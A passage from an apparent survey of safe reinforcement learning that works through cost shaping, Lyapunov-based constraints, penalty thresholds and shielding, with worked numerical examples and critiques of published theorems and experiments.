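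The shaping does not affect the safety test, which uses the true costs. The test estimates a new policy's costs from episodes collected with the old policy, and accepts the new one only if a statistical upper bound on each cost is below that cost's threshold. If the estimates are normally distributed, one round of tests wrongly accepts a policy with probability at most δ. But the algorithm can test several candidates on the same data before it accepts one. With δ = 0.05 and ten candidates, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to 50%.

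### Why shaping the cost requires a new budget

We can shape the safety cost in the same way, by charging

d(x) + β[γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)]

for a step from x to x′, where β is a scale. This cost depends on the next state and can be negative. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) allows for both, since it defines costs as real numbers attached to whole transitions. Markov's inequality from the previous section, however, applies only to the true, non-negative cost.

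If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the expected total becomes

D′_π(x_0) = D_π(x_0) − βΦ(x_0).

In the reward, a constant like this makes no difference because we only compare policies with each other. In a constraint, we compare the total with a fixed number, so the number has to change as well. The condition D_π(x_0) ≤ d0 becomes

D′_π(x_0) ≤ d0 − βΦ(x_0).

Suppose β = 10, Φ(x_0) = 0.3 and the budget is 25. The shaped total cost is 3 lower than the true one, so a policy with a true cost of 28 has a shaped cost of 25, which appears to meet the budget. To keep the true cost within 25, we have to lower the budget for the shaped cost to 22.

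If the potential is not zero at the end, the shaped total also includes βE[γ^T Φ(x_T)]. For a non-negative potential, this term can only increase a policy's apparent cost, so a lowered budget of 22 is still safe. However, that budget may exclude good policies, particularly those whose episodes tend to end near a hazard.

Another option is to use the shaped cost only to improve the policy and the true cost to adjust the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier then responds to true violations, and the budget can stay the same. For a fixed multiplier, shaping does not change which policy is best.

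### A potential based on the time to a violation

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shapes costs that would otherwise appear only when a constraint is violated. When costs are this rare, a heavy penalty can make the agent unnecessarily cautious early in training. The constraints prohibit certain sequences of events, such as moving left, right, left and right in a row. A finite automaton tracks how much of a prohibited sequence has occurred, and the agent observes the automaton's state q along with the environment.

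Let t(q) be the expected number of steps from q to a violation under the current policy. The potential is

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(t(q) / t_base), where t_base = episode length / cost limit.

The baseline time t_base is the average gap between violations for an agent that commits as many violations as the limit allows. If an episode has 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 violations, t_base is 40 steps. A state with an expected 40 steps to a violation therefore has a potential of 1/2. If the expected time is 10 steps, the potential is (1/2)^(10/40) ≈ 0.84. With β = 10 and no discount, moving from the first state to the second adds 3.4 to the cost, and moving back subtracts the same amount.

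With a limit of zero, t_base would be infinite and every state would have a potential of 1, so the shaping would give no information. Quint and colleagues handle that case separately by blocking any action that would immediately violate the constraint.

The potential depends on the policy, because a safer policy takes longer to violate the constraint. Quint and colleagues estimate t(q) from recorded episodes and update it only between episodes, so the potential is fixed within each episode and the summation proof applies. But each update changes the initial potential, and therefore the correct budget. The table shows these changes for β = 10 and a true budget of 25.

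| Expected steps from the start to a violation | Initial potential | Budget for the shaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 16.6 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
| 69.5 | 0.30 | 22.0 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 24.4 |

If we leave the budget at 25, the error is largest for the most dangerous policies. A policy that violates the constraint after 10 steps on average gets a deduction of 8.4, compared with 0.6 for one that violates it after 160.

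An update in the middle of an episode would also disrupt the cancellation. Suppose a state's potential is 0.5 when the agent enters and an update lowers it to 0.3 before the agent leaves. Shaping adds 0.5 on entry but subtracts only 0.3 on exit, so with β = 10 the agent receives an extra penalty of 2 that has nothing to do with safety. A potential that changes with time can still work if the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on entering it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that potentials of the form Φ(x,t) preserve the optimal policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) found a way to convert any extra reward into a potential that also depends on the action, but Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

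Updating the potential also affects the cost critic. A critic trained with Φ_old estimates D_π − βΦ_old, so after an update we have to add β(Φ_old − Φ_new) to its estimates or retrain it. Stored transitions should contain the true cost, so that the agent can apply the current potential when it reuses them.

Errors in t(q) do not threaten safety if the budget shift uses the same potential, since any function of the state is a valid potential. Mixing discount conventions is more serious. Suppose the budget limits the undiscounted cost, but the shaping term uses γ = 0.99. Each step then subtracts an extra 0.01 × βΦ from the shaped cost, and these terms never cancel. If Φ averages 0.5 and β = 10, they total about 50 over 1,000 steps. Together with the initial shift of 3, they would let a policy with a true cost of 78 meet a budget of 25.

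### The Lyapunov function as a potential

Chow and colleagues describe a Lyapunov function as a type of scalar potential function. We can make the connection exact by moving L(x) to the left side of the Lyapunov condition:

d(x) + Σ_a π(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) L(x′) − L(x) ≤ 0.

The left side is the expected safety cost at x after undiscounted shaping with L as the potential and β = 1. The Lyapunov condition therefore requires the expected shaped cost to be at most zero in every state. Summing the expected shaped costs over the steps gives D_π(x_0) − L(x_0) ≤ 0, which is the earlier safety proof in another form. The requirement that L be zero at the terminal state is the zero-potential condition of the shaping theorem.

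For the puddle robot with L(S) = 0.5 and L(H) = 2, the first move has a shaped cost of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 if it enters the puddle and −0.5 if it takes the corridor. These average to zero when the robot has a 1-in-4 chance of taking the shortcut through the puddle. In the puddle, a failed attempt to leave has a shaped cost of 1 and a successful one has a shaped cost of 1 − 2 = −1, which also average to zero.

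Shaping alone does not restrict the agent at each step. With L as the potential, the budget for the total shaped cost is d0 − L(x_0), and a policy's shaped cost may exceed zero in some states if lower costs in other states make up for it. The Lyapunov method rules out such policies, but the agent can check its condition one state at a time.

Lyapunov functions can also shape the reward. Kushwaha and Biron's review lists this separately from methods that use the Lyapunov function as a constraint, as a critic or in a penalty for violations. A Lyapunov potential in the reward can speed up learning, but by the shaping theorem it cannot make an unsafe optimal policy safe.

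Although L acts as a potential, the auxiliary cost ε used to build it is not a potential difference in general. In an undiscounted episode, potential differences add up to −Φ(x_0) on every route, but the puddle robot's constant ε = 0.053 adds up to 0.32 in the corridor and to an average of 0.16 on the shortcut. Adding ε to the agent's safety cost would therefore penalise long routes.

Under the baseline policy alone, ε(x) equals the expected fall of a potential, namely u = L − D_πB:

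ε(x) = u(x) − Σ_a π_B(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) u(x′).

Changing the policy changes the next states and therefore the expected fall, but it does not change ε(x). The exception is a constant ε in the discounted, never-ending problems of Sikchi and colleagues, where a constant potential of −ε/(1 − γ) produces exactly ε at each step.

### A potential on the accumulated violation

Some tasks run continuously, so the constraint limits the average safety cost per step instead of an episode total. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, shape the reward for such problems with a potential that depends on past violations. Let b be the limit on the average cost. The agent keeps a running total z of d − b, which starts at zero, and adds z to its state. Its shaped reward is

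r(x,a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the total after the step. The potential is a Huber function, which is quadratic at first and then linear:

- Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) for 0 < z ≤ W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) for z > W

The slope of Φ is the current weight on safety cost. It is zero while the agent is within its limit, then rises in proportion to the accumulated violation until it reaches its maximum, Λ, at a violation of W. Yu and colleagues set W = √N for a run of N steps and Λ = 2/κ, where κ is a margin by which at least one policy can stay below the limit. With N = 10,000 and κ = 0.1, W is 100 and Λ is 20. The weight is then 10 at an accumulated violation of 50, and stays at 20 from 100 onwards. With a purely quadratic potential, the weight would keep rising, and the resulting very large rewards and penalties would weaken the learning guarantee.

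A Lagrange multiplier also raises the penalty after violations, but each change gives the agent a new reward function to learn. Here the reward function stays fixed because the penalty depends on z, which is part of the state. The agent can calculate z′ from the known safety cost, so it only has to learn the original transition probabilities.

Over the whole run, the shaping terms sum to −Φ(z_end), where z_end is the final accumulated violation. A final potential caused problems in the time-out examples, but here it is the penalty that enforces the constraint.

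Yu and colleagues first prove that, with high probability,

regret + Φ(z_end) ≤ Õ(√N),

where regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Since Φ is never negative, the regret is at most Õ(√N). The bound on violations takes another step, because an agent that breaks the limit can earn more than the best safe policy and so have negative regret. The optimal Lagrange multiplier λ* limits this gain to roughly λ* per unit of violation, and λ* is at most 1/κ. The potential eventually charges 2/κ per unit, so large violations cost more than they can earn. It follows that z_end is also at most Õ(√N).

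The average violation per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a run four times as long has about half the average violation. The best previous rate for a computationally efficient method in this setting was N^(2/3) for both regret and total violation. The guarantee covers only the running total, so individual policies can exceed the limit during learning, and a period of low cost can offset later violations.

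The proof also requires a finite set of states and actions, known rewards and costs, and a known margin κ. The agent must be able to travel between all states that it can keep revisiting, and it must know how much the starting state affects the optimal policy's long-run totals. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is slow. For S states, A actions and N steps, the number of operations grows as S²A N^(5/2). With 10 states, 2 actions and 10,000 steps, this is about two trillion, mainly because the algorithm has to plan for up to four million possible values of z.

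## Penalties sized by the time to failure or to the goal

Using a penalty instead of a budget removes the need for a cost critic and for a Lagrange multiplier or baseline policy. If we subtract enough reward for unsafe states, every policy that reaches them scores worse than one that avoids them, and a standard algorithm can find a safe policy by maximising reward. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) add in *ROSARL* that a safety cost can be as hard to specify as a reward, so a designer who uses both has two difficult jobs. The size of the penalty needed depends on how long the agent can put off a failure or how long an episode can last.

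### A threshold from the time to failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but will lead to one whatever the agent does, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. The agent has to avoid these states as well as the failure itself, so the penalty must be large enough to affect a decision made several steps earlier.

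Suppose that transitions are deterministic, rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and failure follows an unsafe action within H steps. For the car, H depends on the time it takes to brake to a halt. After a failure the agent receives −w at every step forever. An unsafe action can therefore earn at most r_max for H steps and then −w forever, which has a discounted value of

[r_max (1 − γ^H) − w γ^H] / (1 − γ).

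An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe action is always worse if

r_max (1 − γ^H) − w γ^H < r_min,

or, after rearranging,

w > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards in [0, 1] and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 1/0.9^10 − 1 ≈ 1.87 for H = 10 and about 37,600 for H = 100. The penalty has to grow this much because discounting multiplies the penalty for a failure 100 steps away by 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. With γ = 0.99, the thresholds are only 0.11 and 1.73.

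H has to count the step that takes the unsafe action. Thomas and colleagues define H from the irrecoverable state, one step later, but their proof uses the same H when counting from the unsafe action. Suppose failure comes one step after the irrecoverable state, with γ = 0.9 and rewards in [0, 1]. The printed formula then gives a threshold of 0.11. With w = 0.2, which is above that threshold, an unsafe action can still earn 1 + 0.9 before the failure and lose 1.62 after it, for a total of 0.28, while a safe action may earn nothing. Counting both steps gives the correct threshold of 0.23.

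A bonus for every step before failure has the same effect as a penalty. Adding b to each of these rewards lowers the threshold by b, so in the example with H = 10, a bonus above 1.87 makes the penalty unnecessary.

To use the threshold, the agent has to predict which actions lead to failure. Thomas and colleagues extend the proof to a learned model that gives a set of possible next states, provided the set always contains the true one. The agent plans for the worst state in the set, so its value estimates are never too high. Every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ), so an action whose estimate reaches that level must be safe. In unfamiliar states the set may be so large that no action's estimate reaches that level, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues found that planning for the worst case was too conservative and hurt exploration, so the algorithm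 they tested averages over several models instead.

### Safe value functions

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that a penalty can make an agent safe in a deterministic environment without distorting its choice among safe policies. Their proof uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. If failure always comes within T_f steps outside the kernel, then for any penalty above some finite threshold, every policy that maximises the penalised reward is both safe and optimal among safe policies.

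Larger penalties do no harm in this theory because a safe agent never incurs them. Raising the penalty from just above the threshold to a million lowers the values of states outside the kernel but does not change any values inside it.

Here the agent receives the penalty once, when it fails. With rewards in [0, 1], γ = 0.9, T_f = 10 and a safe policy that may receive no reward, Massiani and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 22.9. The corrected formula of Thomas and colleagues gives 2.19 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 21.9. The first threshold is higher by 1 because its calculation lets the agent still collect a reward of 1 in the failure state.

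Massiani and colleagues illustrate the role of time with a robot on a shelf. From the edge, the robot needs 5 units of time to drive to the far end, and earns −1 per unit on the way. If it drives off the edge instead, it falls for T_f units, earns +1 per unit as it falls, and then breaks. Rewards at time t count for e^(−t/σ), so a small σ makes the robot short-sighted. At the edge, it stays on the shelf if the penalty for breaking exceeds

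σ (2 − e^(−5/σ)) e^(T_f/σ) − σ.

With σ = 1, the threshold is 4.4 for a fall of 1 unit and 295 for a fall of 5 units. For the 1-unit fall, it rises to 59 if σ = 0.2, because breaking seems far away, and to 5.4 if σ = 10, because the robot gives more weight to the whole cost of driving to the far end.

When one failure leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the first one. If we penalise the robot for leaving the shelf rather than hitting the floor, a penalty of 2 is enough even for the longer fall.

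The penalty threshold also depends on the task reward. In the satellite simulation, with γ = 0.6, a reward given only for staying at the target orbit needs no more than a tiny penalty. A reward for being near the right altitude at any speed raises the threshold to 111, because a satellite can collect it on the way to a crash. Subtracting reward for high speed and fuel use raises the threshold to 136, because some safe states then have low values.

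The proof requires exact values, but a neural network that has to fit a very large negative value just outside the kernel may also estimate values just inside it less accurately. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for learned value functions, and they do not cover random transitions.

### Diameter and controllability

When transitions are random, a risky action may cause a failure only occasionally. The penalty then has to make up for the small difference in probability between a risky action and a safer one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues study undiscounted episodes that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever state it starts from. Their penalty depends on two quantities:

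- The diameter is the longest expected time to termination from any state, under any deterministic policy that is certain to terminate.
- The controllability is the smallest difference between two policies in their probability of ending safely, where each pair is compared in the state where they differ most.

The Minmax penalty is the reward

(r_min − r_max) × diameter / controllability,

or r_min if that is lower. The reasoning is that a riskier policy can earn at most about (r_max − r_min) × diameter more than a safer one before the episode ends. But it fails more often, by at least the controllability. If the penalty multiplied by this difference exceeds the extra reward, the riskier policy scores worse.

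Their example is a chain of four states: a start s0, an unsafe state s1, an intermediate state s2 and a goal s3. From s0, action a1 leads to s2 with probability 1 − p and to s1 with probability p, and a2 reverses these probabilities. From s2, both actions reach the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leave the agent in s2. The reward is −1 for each move, except a move into s1, for which it is the penalty u.

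If p = 1/4, action a1 ends safely with probability 3/4 and a2 with probability 1/4, so the controllability is 1/2. The longest expected time to termination is 2 steps, when taking a1 from s0. The Minmax penalty is therefore (−1 − 0) × 2 / (1/2) = −4.

We can compare this with the penalty needed to make a1 the better action. The route through s2 takes 1 + 4/3 = 7/3 moves on average, so a1 earns ¾ × (−7/3) + ¼u and a2 earns ¼ × (−7/3) + ¾u. Action a1 is better whenever u is below −7/3, so a penalty of −3 would be enough.

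### Two errors in the Minmax theorem

By the theorem, any reward below the Minmax penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe. Both results hold whatever the task rewards are.

The chain contradicts the second part, because −3 is above −4 and still gives a safe policy. A simpler counterexample is a task in which every ordinary move earns 0, so any negative reward at s1 is enough for a safe policy.

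A penalty that is too small by this formula can still be safe even for the worst task rewards. For the chain, the worst rewards between −1 and 0 are −1 for every move except the one from s0 to s2 under a2, which gets 0. With p = 1/4, these rewards raise the required penalty only to −2.83, so −3 is safe for every task in the range. The table gives the thresholds for several values of p. Any penalty more negative than the threshold makes the optimal policy safe.

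| p | Controllability | Minmax penalty | Threshold for the chain's own rewards | Threshold for the worst task rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.33 | −2.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −10 | −2.67 | −4.67 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | −100 | −2.96 | −27.5 |

As p approaches 1/2, the two actions become almost equally safe, but their expected travel times also become almost equal. The chain's own rewards therefore never require a penalty beyond −3 in this range. Low controllability requires a large penalty only if the task gives a higher reward for taking the riskier action.

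A separate problem is that the definition of controllability, read literally, gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, and the formula then divides by zero. This happens even in the chain, because two policies that differ only in s2 have the same probability of ending safely. Nangue Tasse and colleagues get 1/2 by counting only the choice at s0. We can repair the definition by using the smallest nonzero difference. This is enough for the first part of the theorem, because its proof compares an unsafe policy with a strictly safer one. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy fails with probability 0 or 1, so the repaired controllability is 1.

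A later version, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), corrects the claim about smaller penalties. It redefines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that gives safe optimal policies for all task rewards, and uses the diameter and controllability only to bound this penalty from above and below. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do so efficiently in every case.

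Their practical algorithm uses neither quantity. The agent records the highest and lowest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as its penalty. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present this rule as their main method and stress that it adds no settings to tune.

The rule creates a feedback loop, because the penalty lowers the values from which the agent calculates the next penalty. Suppose the highest value is 1 and some state leads to failure with probability q. If we ignore other rewards, a penalty of size w lowers that state's value to −qw, so the next penalty has size 1 + qw. With repeated updates, the penalty converges to 1/(1 − q), which is 10 for q = 0.9. If failure is certain from that state, the penalty grows as long as the agent keeps visiting the state.

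### Why a fixed penalty does not select a budget

These thresholds separate safe policies from unsafe ones, but a budget often calls for something in between. In the earlier example with a safe 10-step detour and a risky 4-step shortcut, a budget of 0.5 makes it best to take the shortcut half the time. If each step earns −1 and the agent pays w for the shortcut's one unit of safety cost, taking the shortcut with probability q earns

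−10 + q(6 − w).

As with the puddle robot, a fixed penalty can only switch the agent from one route to the other. The agent always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 6 and always takes the detour if it is above 6. At exactly 6, all values of q are equally good, so no penalty makes q = 1/2 the only optimal choice. Small errors in the penalty also have large effects. A penalty of 5.9 leads to twice the permitted safety cost, while 6.1 leads to trips of 10 steps instead of an average of 7.

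In a two-state problem from Massiani and colleagues, only one penalty makes the best policy optimal, and under that penalty a policy that always fails is also optimal.

A fixed penalty can work better when the agent has many separate choices. For example, an agent might have ten optional shortcuts, each with a safety cost of 0.1, that save 1, 2, … and 10 moves. If the penalty is 55 per unit of safety cost, the penalty for each shortcut is 5.5, so the agent takes the five that save at least 6 moves. Its total safety cost is then 0.5, exactly the budget, without any randomising. But the designer has to find a penalty between 50 and 60, and the right range changes with the task. The Lagrange multiplier method automates this search.

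A bonus for randomness, such as the one in Chow and colleagues' smoothed update, can also give a mixture. With weight τ on the bonus, the agent in the two-route example takes the shortcut with probability

1 / (1 + e^((w − 6)/τ)).

A penalty of 6 now gives exactly 1/2, and no other policy ties with it. For a budget of 0.25, the penalty would have to be 6 + 1.1τ. We still need to know how many moves the shortcut saves before we can choose w, so we still have to solve the constrained problem.

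### When no violations are acceptable

Defenders of penalties can reply that many applications don't need an intermediate budget. If d0 = 0 in the two-route example, the detour is the right choice, and any penalty above 6 leads to it.

Massiani and colleagues explain that the problem is easier when the expected safety cost must be zero, because no trajectory is then allowed to fail and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP restricted to the viability kernel. Bellman's principle, which may not hold with a positive budget, therefore holds, and the agent doesn't need to randomise.

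Constrained methods also seem to struggle when the cost limit is zero. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), methods designed for soft constraints either keep violating a hard one or become so cautious that they perform the task very badly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note in their 2024 version that earlier work usually set a large cost limit, such as 25, rather than zero.

The reply is convincing for the final policy in a deterministic environment, but the penalty doesn't make learning safe, because an agent that can't predict failures with a model has to fail to learn about the penalty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* also requires the agent to avoid catastrophic failures without exception, but uses a filter that overrides unsafe actions during training and use. The paper proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance the agent eventually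 reaches. The filter has to recognise unsafe actions before the agent takes them.

Where some risk is unavoidable, a very large penalty can make an agent excessively cautious. Suppose a 4-step route fails 10 times in 10,000 trips and a 1,000-step route fails 9 times. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent prefers the long route once the penalty exceeds 996/0.0001, or about 10 million. It then takes almost 1,000 extra steps per trip to prevent one failure in 10,000 trips. By the definition in *ROSARL*, only the long route is safe. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse, and Massiani and colleagues suggest limiting risk instead when failure cannot be ruled out.

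### A stronger safety term and a worst-case bound

A designer can also add a safety term to the objective and adjust its weight instead of looking for a threshold. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots whose mass, friction and other properties change between episodes. The agent maximises its expected reward plus a weight α times a safety score between −1 and 0. The score is zero for any policy that never incurs a safety cost, so the term does not change how such policies rank relative to one another.

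In the paper's analysis, an action's score is approximately −Q_D(x,a)/D_π(x), the negative of the expected safety cost after the action divided by the policy's average safety cost from that state. The penalty per unit of safety cost is therefore about α/D_π(x), which is smallest in the states where the policy is most dangerous.

Kwon and colleagues combine this with the worst-case bound for CPO, the method that limits how far each update can move the policy. That bound has the form

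new safety cost ≤ old safety cost + K × A.

K depends on the discount factor and the permitted size of the update. A is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the old policy's expected future cost. If rewards are at most r_max in size and safety costs are at most d_max, they show that A is at most about

2 r_max d_max / (α(1 − γ)²) + d_max/(1 − γ).

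A larger α strengthens the safety term and tightens the bound, because it shrinks the bound's first term and leaves the rest unchanged. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = d_max = 1, the limit on A falls from 20,100 at α = 1 to 300 at α = 100.

The derivation assumes exact value functions and a fixed limit on the size of each update. It also assumes that the safety score, which the agent calculates from a small neighbourhood of actions, is close to the ratio above. This last assumption is doubtful because the score sums costs over the neighbourhood, weighted by the probability of each action. It therefore goes to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks, instead of approaching the ratio.

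Even under all the assumptions, the bound does not show that a larger α makes the agent safer. Its second term, 100 in the example, does not depend on α, and A can never exceed 100 even without a safety term, because the discounted cost always lies between 0 and d_max/(1 − γ). Raising α only brings the new bound closer to this existing limit. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, violations did not fall consistently as α rose.

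Their bound for the shield, the part of the method that filters actions while the robot runs, is more informative. The shield predicts the next state for several candidate actions and keeps those that remain safe after allowing for prediction error. Let δ be the probability that the true error exceeds this allowance, and e the long-run share of steps on which the shield finds no safe action. If each unsafe step costs 1, the average safety cost per step is at most

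δ + e(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.02 and e = 0.05, this is 0.069, or about 7 unsafe steps in 100. The guarantee holds only if the error allowance stays accurate as the policy and the robot's surroundings change. Kwon and colleagues also concede that nobody can guarantee e = 0 without complete knowledge of the dynamics.

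## Experiments with the Lyapunov method

Researchers tested the auxiliary-cost Lyapunov method between 2018 and 2021 on grids, simulated robots and one physical robot. When the planner knew the transition probabilities, the policies it returned stayed within the budget, as the proof guarantees. Violations were common when neural networks estimated the quantities in the proof. On one benchmark, about half of the policies a Lyapunov method ran during training were unsafe.

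### Planning with a known map

Chow and colleagues began with a grid of 25 × 25 squares. A robot starts in one corner and has to reach a randomly placed destination on the opposite side. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the destination has a reward of 1,000. With probability 5%, the robot moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. It can drive over obstacles, but each step on one has a safety cost of 1. The safety budget is 5 and the horizon bound is 200 steps. They varied the share of squares with obstacles from 0 to 0.5 and averaged the results over 20 trials.

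The budget matters only on the denser grids. The shortest route averages 36 moves, so a robot that ignored evenly scattered obstacles would hit about 4 of them at a density of 0.1 and about 11 at 0.3.

Every method started from a baseline that minimised safety cost. The table summarises where they ended.

| Method | Safety cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Within budget at all densities | Good at all densities |
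| Safe value iteration | Within budget at all densities | Near-optimal on sparse grids, worse on dense ones |
| Step-wise limit; Gábor and Kalmár's bound | Within budget | Close to the initial baseline |
| Lagrangian method | Over budget on dense grids | Near-optimal in most settings |

The cautious methods barely improved because the step-wise limit allows an expected safety cost of only 5/200 = 0.025 on the next step. A robot with obstacles on three sides has a 3.75% chance of slipping onto one, so accidental slips alone put it over the limit.

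Chow and colleagues attribute the falling rewards of safe value iteration to numerical instability. Its policies stayed safe anyway, because the safety proof does not depend on the reward estimate. The theory does not explain the good rewards of safe policy iteration. The optimality theorem would require the baseline and the optimal policy to be almost identical on this grid, and a baseline that puts avoiding obstacles above all else differs too much from the optimal policy. The results also do not show which auxiliary cost works best, because Chow and colleagues report no comparison between the largest-sum rule in the printed algorithm and a constant ε.

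They also timed the methods on a 60 × 60 grid. Each round of policy improvement took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed 60 rounds (roughly 1,500 seconds) and safe value iteration about 200 (roughly 5,000 seconds). Solving the whole problem as one linear program took more than 9,500 seconds but gave the exact optimum. Anyone who knows the map and can wait three hours therefore has little reason to use the Lyapunov method, which is worth using mainly on problems where the agent has to learn.

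### Learned critics and a random start

For those problems, Chow and colleagues built two learning algorithms. Safe DQN combines safe value iteration with the deep Q-network, a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate future reward. Safe policy improvement is based on safe policy iteration. Both use the learned cost and stopping-time critics to set a constant ε. The agent solves the small linear program for the best permitted action probabilities at a sample of states, then trains a policy network to imitate the solutions. It acts using this network, which may violate constraints that the original solutions satisfy.

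The agents learned on the same kind of grid, in episodes of 100 steps, with budgets of 1 and 5. Some received only their position, and others received an image of the whole map. The baseline changed every 50 episodes.

To make the task harder, Chow and colleagues started from a random policy, so the agents did not have the safe baseline that the theorem assumes. If obstacles cover 30% of the grid, an agent that wanders for 100 steps spends about 30 of them on obstacles. With a budget of 5, the slack is −25 and ε is −0.25. The check from the section on stopping times, ΔD ≤ ε(1 − ΔT), then becomes

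ΔD ≤ 0.25 (ΔT − 1),

where ΔD and ΔT are the extra safety cost and extra steps from following the new policy once. In an area without obstacles ΔD is zero, so a change passes only if it makes the episode at least one step longer. The negative ε has turned the charge for time into a subsidy. If every episode already runs into the time-out, the agent cannot lengthen it, and no action passes. The pseudo-code takes a safe policy as its input and has no rule for this situation, so the theory does not explain how the agents found their first safe policy.

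In all four combinations of input and budget, the Lyapunov agents reached good rewards within the budget, in some cases close to those of unconstrained agents. Chow and colleagues observed that once one of these agents had found a safe policy, all its later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and violated the budget more during training, even though Chow and colleagues had searched extensively for a good multiplier. Learning the multiplier instead gave similar or worse results.

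The fact that agents stayed safe after reaching a safe policy is evidence that the errors in the critics and the imitation were small enough on this grid. It does not cover earlier violations, which would do as much damage on a physical robot as later ones. The curves are also averages over trials, which can hide an unsafe agent. If 19 agents have an expected safety cost of 4 and one has a cost of 20, the average is 4.8, which is within the budget of 5.

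### Adding memory and uncertainty estimates

The unsafe phase can last for most of the training. Jeddi and colleagues ran safe DQN in 2021 on similar grids, with the same network sizes and training settings, and found that it reached a safe policy only at the end. Their own method stayed within the budget from the first episodes. It also earned more reward than safe DQN, especially on grids with an obstacle density above 0.3.

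Their method leaves ε as it was, a constant calculated from the two learned critics. It adds a transformer, a type of neural network that can draw on the whole history of an episode, and a group of networks that predict the probability of a violation over the next few steps. Disagreement among the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. The agent then chooses the action that minimises

λ_e × (average predicted probability) + λ_v × (standard deviation of the predictions).

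The early safety is therefore weak evidence for the Lyapunov condition. The condition applies to the policy the agent learns, but according to the pseudo-code, the agent chooses its training actions by this second rule, so the learned policy can pass every check while the agent acts differently. The uncertainty estimates are not used to compute ε either, so an underestimated stopping time would still make the auxiliary cost too large.

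The printed rule also seems to have a sign error. Jeddi and colleagues set λ_v to −2,000. Because the agent minimises the sum, a negative weight favours the actions whose risk is most uncertain. They intended the opposite, so their program may use a different sign convention.

Their results for the Lagrangian method are hard to reconcile. In the comparison across obstacle densities, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the budget of 5 at almost all densities, but with much lower rewards. In the comparison of training runs, which includes the same budget, they say the Lagrangian methods cannot reach a safe policy.

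### Projecting parameters or actions

On a grid, the agent chooses among four moves, but a robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as the torque at each joint. The agent cannot solve a linear program over infinitely many actions. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* introduced two alternatives to the linear program in 2019. Chow, Nachum and colleagues presented a revised version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, at a robotics conference in 2020. Both versions use the constant for discounted costs, ε = (1 − γ) × slack.

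The first alternative, parameter projection, restricts how the weights of the policy network can change. Let θ_B be the current weights and b the direction in which the expected safety cost rises fastest, averaged over sampled states. The new weights θ have to satisfy

bᵀ(θ − θ_B) ≤ ε.

Among the weights that pass the averaged check described earlier, the agent chooses those that maximize predicted reward minus a penalty for changing the policy's behaviour too much. The proof of safety does not apply to this check, which CPO also uses.

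The second alternative, action projection, keeps a check in each state. The policy network proposes an action a_θ, and a final layer moves it just far enough to pass. Let a_B be the baseline's action and c the gradient of the cost critic at a_B, which measures how quickly the expected safety cost rises as the action changes. The check is cᵀ(a − a_B) ≤ ε, and the closest action that passes is

a = a_θ − λc, with λ = max(0, [cᵀ(a_θ − a_B) − ε] / cᵀc).

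Suppose the baseline steers straight ahead (a_B = 0), the network outputs a_θ = 0.5, each unit of steering adds 2 to the expected safety cost, and ε = 0.2. Then λ = (1 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2, and the layer reduces the action to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which adds exactly 0.2 to the expected cost.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* prints the formula with a plus sign in front of λc. In the example, this sign would raise the action to 0.9 and add 1.8 to the expected cost, nine times the allowance. The conference version has the correct sign and also lets the designer mix some of the baseline's action into the proposal before the projection.

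The check treats the safety cost as linear in the action, and a curved cost can break the guarantee even if the critic is perfect. If steering by a adds 2a + 5a² instead of 2a, the permitted action of 0.1 adds 0.25 instead of 0.2. With γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.05 at every step can raise the total by 5. The agents in the experiments also drew their actions from a normal distribution, so an action could fall outside the permitted range even when the mean was inside it.

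### Results on simulated robots

The two versions report the same four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

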